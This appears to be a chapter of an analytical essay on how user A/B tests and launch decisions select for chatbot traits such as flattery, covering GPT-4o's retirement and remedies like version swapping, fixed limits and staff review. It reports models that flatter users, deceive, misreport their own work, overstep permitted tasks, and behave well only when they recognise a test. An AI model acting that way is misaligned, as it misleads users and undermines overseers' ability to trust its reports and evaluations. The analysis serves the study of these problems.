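User tests compare new candidates, but people can also become attached to an old model and fight to keep it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the company removed GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI changed course within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers, who got the model back. Altman said that some users had told him nobody had ever supported them before.

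In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It added that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a more developed personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

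That percentage may understate how common the attachment was. Fortune (2026) estimated that it represented about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times investigation reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger. The model had also come back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, so if OpenAI counted all users, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o was higher.

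Of all the ways users influence later versions, this one rewards the effects that take longest to develop. An A/B test gives a candidate a few weeks to win users over, while GPT-4o had more than a year. No new candidate can match that, so attachment favours the model already in service. The company can't have intended this when it planned the launch, because it planned to remove GPT-4o.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers a simpler explanation, that users of any large product hate change. If so, their protests protect every trait of the old model equally, which slows change from version to version without pushing it in any direction. If users had instead come to depend on GPT-4o's warmth, their protests protect the traits that foster dependence. OpenAI's account mentions both the time people needed to adapt and the warmth they missed. Complaints about a later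 model lend some support to Platformer's view. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes users who valued GPT-5.6 for its writing, its grasp of nuance and its usefulness in security research.

Even so, the protests had limited effect on which models survived. They kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026. Despite the complaints, OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the end date for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and told users it would generally retire models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. This policy limits how long attachment to any one model can build up.

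Users' attachment to GPT-4o probably had more effect on its successors, which took on some but not all of its manner. Fortune reports that GPT-4o's users found GPT-5.2 a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model.

Software developers could still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which gives other programs access to its models. OpenAI scheduled the oldest of these versions for removal on 23 October 2026, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 for the rest. Some supporters now want to take the decision about removal away from the company. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's parameters without the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, others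 could run GPT-4o and build on it for as long as they wanted.

### What interrupts the build-up

A new pretrained model inherits nothing directly from its predecessors' post-training. Smaller changes also weaken this inheritance. The January 2025 update moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and newer data can shift a model's habits in ways unrelated to the last test. But newer internet text also contains more chatbot writing, which may bring some of the old habits back.

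Developers also change their minds about what they want. OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o, then worried two months later that it wasn't connecting with users. On 16 March 2026, 13 days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated the model to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", which closely resembles the hints in the earlier invented example. OpenAI doesn't explain how the habit arose or whether it had brought people back, but the episode shows that such habits reach the public and that staff can act against one they notice.

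A company can withdraw a new version because it does worse on a measure other than the one the company meant to improve. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automatic monitoring found an increase in content flags.

Finally, selection has had few chances to act. At GPT-4o's rate of five major updates in its first year, ten rounds would take two years, longer than its time as ChatGPT's main model. This limit is weakening as updates become more frequent. The release notes list five changes to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, about as many in four months as GPT-4o had in a year. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, Goldman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that models increasingly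 change through continuous, incremental updates.

Faster releases make little difference if each version inherits only half of what the last one gained, because five rounds already produce 3.4 of the possible 3.5 points. With full inheritance, every extra round adds another 1.7 points. Small updates are likely to increase both the number of rounds and the share inherited, since a developer who adjusts an existing model slightly keeps most of its behavior.

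## Ways to weaken the pressure

A user test rewards a candidate for influencing people when that influence raises the candidate's own score. A developer can weaken this pressure by keeping the influence from affecting the score, scoring something else, letting staff overrule the result, or comparing fewer candidates. Each option has drawbacks, and some also discard influence that users would want to keep.

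### Asking people who are new to the candidate

The simplest change is to score single answers. A program picks people who use the current version, shows each person one answer from a candidate, records any rating and then leaves that person out of the rest of the test. Because each person sees only one candidate answer, trust or habits that a candidate created earlier can't raise its ratings.

This method uses up people quickly. If one answer in 100 gets a rating, collecting 5,000 ratings for each of five candidates takes 2.5 million people. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, so OpenAI could supply that many, but a small company couldn't. The method also doesn't reduce the advantage of immediate appeal. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated agreeable replies higher after reading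 just one, so a flattering candidate would still win.

OpenAI uses a related method to predict how often a new model will break its rules. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used people's conversations with the predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. OpenAI made the same kind of estimate for GPT-5.5, using conversations it had stripped of identifying details. It says its earlier research could predict whether violations would rise very significantly.

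Because another model shaped these conversations, a candidate gains nothing by steering the people in them. For the same reason, the estimate can't reveal a candidate that goes wrong only after weeks with the same person, such as one that gradually talks people into a delusion.

### Moving users between candidates

A developer can keep the ordinary two-week test but randomly reassign each user to a version every day. Suppose it has 100,000 users and is comparing four candidates with the version in service. The program picks each account's version by scrambling the account's identifier together with the date. About 20,000 people use each version on any one day, and the developer compares the ratings they give that day.

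Suppose a candidate, M, leaves people in such a good mood that they rate whatever they read the next day 2 points higher. In an ordinary test, M's ratings rise by the full 2 points. With daily swapping, a fifth of every version's users had M the day before, so every version's ratings rise by 0.4 points and M gets no advantage.

The draw has to be random. If the developer instead never gave anyone the same version two days running, none of M's users would have had M the day before, but a quarter of each rival's users would have. The rivals would gain 0.5 points and M would gain nothing. Under the same rule, a candidate that left people irritable would lower its rivals' ratings but not its own.

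Random swapping doesn't fully remove the advantage a model gains by changing users' tastes. If using M leads people to expect praise and only M provides it, the new taste raises only M's ratings. When the taste lasts a day, M gains 0.4 points instead of 2. But if a single day with M changed someone's taste permanently, about 95% of M's users on the last day of the test would already have the new taste, and swapping would reduce M's gain very little.

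Because chat products keep a history, someone may also reopen yesterday's conversation, and a new version that reads M's earlier replies may copy their tone. To avoid this, the developer can keep each conversation with the version that began it and score only conversations that begin that day. The design works poorly for return rates, because if the developer credits Tuesday's visit to Monday's version, M again benefits from its effect on people, though only over one day instead of 14.

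The evidence for swapping which version each person uses comes from toy experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Swapping worked in the two simplest tests but failed on the simulated news site. On a real product it would have one statistical advantage, because each person would judge several versions and the differences between generous and harsh raters would largely cancel out. But the assistant's manner would change every morning, which some people would find irritating even if they liked every version.

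Swapping versions also hides long-term usefulness. A candidate that spends its first day asking about someone's allergies, budget and kitchen may get poor ratings for it, then plan much better meals for the next two weeks. With five versions in the test, the other four plan four-fifths of those meals, using the stored answers without getting the poor ratings for asking. The candidate would lose, although people would be better off keeping it.

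It makes sense to run two tests at once, one in which users swap between versions and one in which each user stays with a single version throughout. If candidate M leads by 3 points among users who stay and by 1 point among those who swap, about 2 points of its lead come from M's effect on its own users over time. Staff still have to find out whether those users learned something from M or became dependent on it, but they know which candidate to investigate.

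### Surveys after the test

A developer can also ask a random sample of people from each test group how things turned out six weeks after the test ends, such as whether an interview went well, whether they regret a message they sent to their sister, and whether they see their friends more or less than before.

Few people answer surveys. If the developer asks 10,000 users of each candidate and 5% reply, it has 500 answers per candidate. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more, whereas a large A/B test can detect a gap in return rates of less than one point. Surveys this small can reveal a large harm but can't rank close candidates.

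People who have left the product are less likely to reply to a later survey. People whom a chatbot has misled may say they are happy. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in thumbs-up ratings, and asking later doesn't fix it. Questions about events, such as whether the interview led to a job, are safer than questions about satisfaction. Ranking candidate models by how well people say they are doing would create a new pressure towards models that convince people they are doing well.

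### Limits that a winner may not breach

Developers can also keep the main measure and set a limit on a second one, such as a test of flattery. In an earlier invented example, five candidates scored 55, 58, 60, 62 and 70 on such a test, and the old version scored 40. With a limit of 60, the developer can release only one of the first three, however well users like the others. With a limit of 40, no candidate qualifies and the old version stays. A limit can block flattery that training has put into every candidate, which choosing among them can't do.

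The limit on flattery has to be a fixed score. If each release may instead score up to 2 points higher than the last, ten releases can add 20 points without breaking the rule.

OpenAI compares new models mainly with their immediate predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, includes tests in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. The figures below are the shares of the model's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies:

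| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for the August one. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression and released the model anyway. It said that it had seen no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tested the model on live users, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. GPT-5.3 Instant had done worse than either version, so the August version would have passed a fixed limit set at that model's level.

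This resembles April 2025, when good live results also outweighed a warning from another source. This time, though, the live results measured the harm itself, which is much better evidence than users' approval. Its weakness is that conversations where the harm could occur are rare. If one user in 1,000 has such a conversation during the test and the model answers 1% of them badly, a group of 100,000 users gets one bad answer on average. Doubling the rate would produce two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

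The emotional reliance results show how a limit set relative to the previous model can drift. The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, and OpenAI described the two models as largely comparable. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and several such differences in a row can add up.

### Letting staff overrule the numbers

Reviewers can object to problems that no test measures. After the GPT-4o rollback in 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

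If the rule had been in force that April, the Model Behavior team's unease about HH could have stopped its release. The rule delays releases and makes the product depend more on the taste of a few employees. It also depends on managers to apply it. Outsiders can learn that staff blocked a model if the company announces it, but they can't count the objections that managers dismissed. The volunteers are a weak safeguard, because people who sign up to try a new chatbot early probably like chatbots more than most people do.

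In its first statement, OpenAI also proposed letting people choose among several default personalities. That somewhat reduces the pressure on the default, because a company no longer has to please everyone with one personality. It also lets a lonely person choose the most flattering personality and keep it.

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy in live tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a fall in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users for GPT-5's main model. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's summary, a reduction of more than two-thirds from the model's predecessor. These are company figures, but the lack of such measurements allowed HH to be released, and a developer who counts sycophantic replies during an A/B test can set a limit on them.

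*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, also found that GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, though it still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also compared its October tests of GPT-5 through the API with another group's results from mid-August. GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's was about the same. A test at launch may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves two months later.

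In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed 30 decisions with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. When the models had ordinary instructions, they were sycophantic on average across the tasks, in both agreement and flattery. The result pools the two models, so GPT-4o may account for much of it.

Since then, sycophancy has become less prominent in OpenAI's reports. The August report on GPT-5.6 has sections on emotional reliance and hallucination but none headed sycophancy. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception of users at some length but has no section headed sycophancy either. OpenAI may still run the tests, but outsiders can't check the trend across models without the numbers.

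### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Users would have noticed that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra. It wrote better, was less lazy and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. She told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name,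 according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test for this fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. The next version of GPT-6 Astra then fell short on staying within scope, so good behaviour, like flattery, may not carry over from one version to the next.

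The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a more capable model because of how it behaves. It doesn't show that the company would keep its 2025 promise to act on a hunch, because here the objection came with test results. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. A model that users like but that flatters them a little too much would be harder to give up.

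### Fewer candidates and fixed criteria

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to cap the number of private variants a company can test and to publish every score. A cap directly weakens selection. In the earlier example, choosing among five candidates by return rate raised flattery by 1.7 points on average. Choosing among three raises it by 1.3, and the company's gain in return rate shrinks by the same proportion. A company can get around an arena's cap by comparing 27 variants on its own users and entering the best three.

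If a company publishes the score of every variant it tests, outsiders can see how many it tried and allow for luck. This protects people who read the leaderboard from inflated claims, but it doesn't weaken selection for a trait that voters actually like. A developer that retests its finalists to remove luck will select for that trait more reliably.

The developer can instead set numerical launch criteria before any results come in, then release the first candidate that meets them. Suppose the criterion is a return rate that excludes only the worst 16% of candidates. A candidate that passes is on average 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five, and the rise in flattery shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.4. The developer also gives up three-quarters of the gain in return rate. That is a large sacrifice for a company with a target for daily users, and only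 its own discipline stops it from testing four more candidates and releasing the best.

### Candidates that only look safe

Screening candidates with safety tests is also selection, and it favours whatever helps a candidate pass. Suppose 10% of a developer's candidates behave well only when they recognise a test. If all of these pass and 30% of the others do, the candidates that only look safe make up 27% of those that pass. If they also make up 27% of the next batch, and that batch faces the same tests, they will make up 55% of those that pass.

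OpenAI's models increasingly recognise tests. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the card's main findings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller GPT-6.2 model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. The blogger argues that similar scores then mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to spot them.

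Nothing published shows that OpenAI's choice of models caused this. More capable models may be better at noticing an artificial situation. But a developer who rejects candidates for failing safety tests favors any that notice they are being tested, and couldn't detect this effect from the numbers alone.

One defence is to keep some tests out of training, for the reason given in the earlier example of the 1,000 models. Another is to make the test resemble real work so closely that a model can't tell the difference. The OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's own Codex traffic. Such a simulation costs more than a fixed set of questions and covers only situations that have already come up.

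### What regulators have asked

Most of these remedies depend on the developer's goodwill, and outsiders can check very few of them. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots work as companions. The FTC was particularly interested in children. Its questions included how the companies make money from user engagement, and how they measure and test for negative effects before and after release.

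The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply. Such orders let the agency carry out a broad study without pursuing a specific law enforcement action, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. More than a year later, no findings appear to be public. In January 2026, a lawyer whose firm had sued Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide requested the agency's internal records on harm to children, including its communications with the companies, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

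An FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers became public on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency plans to demand information and seek testimony from top executives. It will look at unfair and deceptive practices, and probably at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The article doesn't mention engagement.

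To judge how a company chose which model version to release, a regulator would need to know how many candidates it compared, which measures decided the choice, how long the test lasted and how the rejected candidates scored. The states now suing OpenAI over engagement may get some of these answers before regulators do, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. Those might include the results of the candidates that lost to HH.
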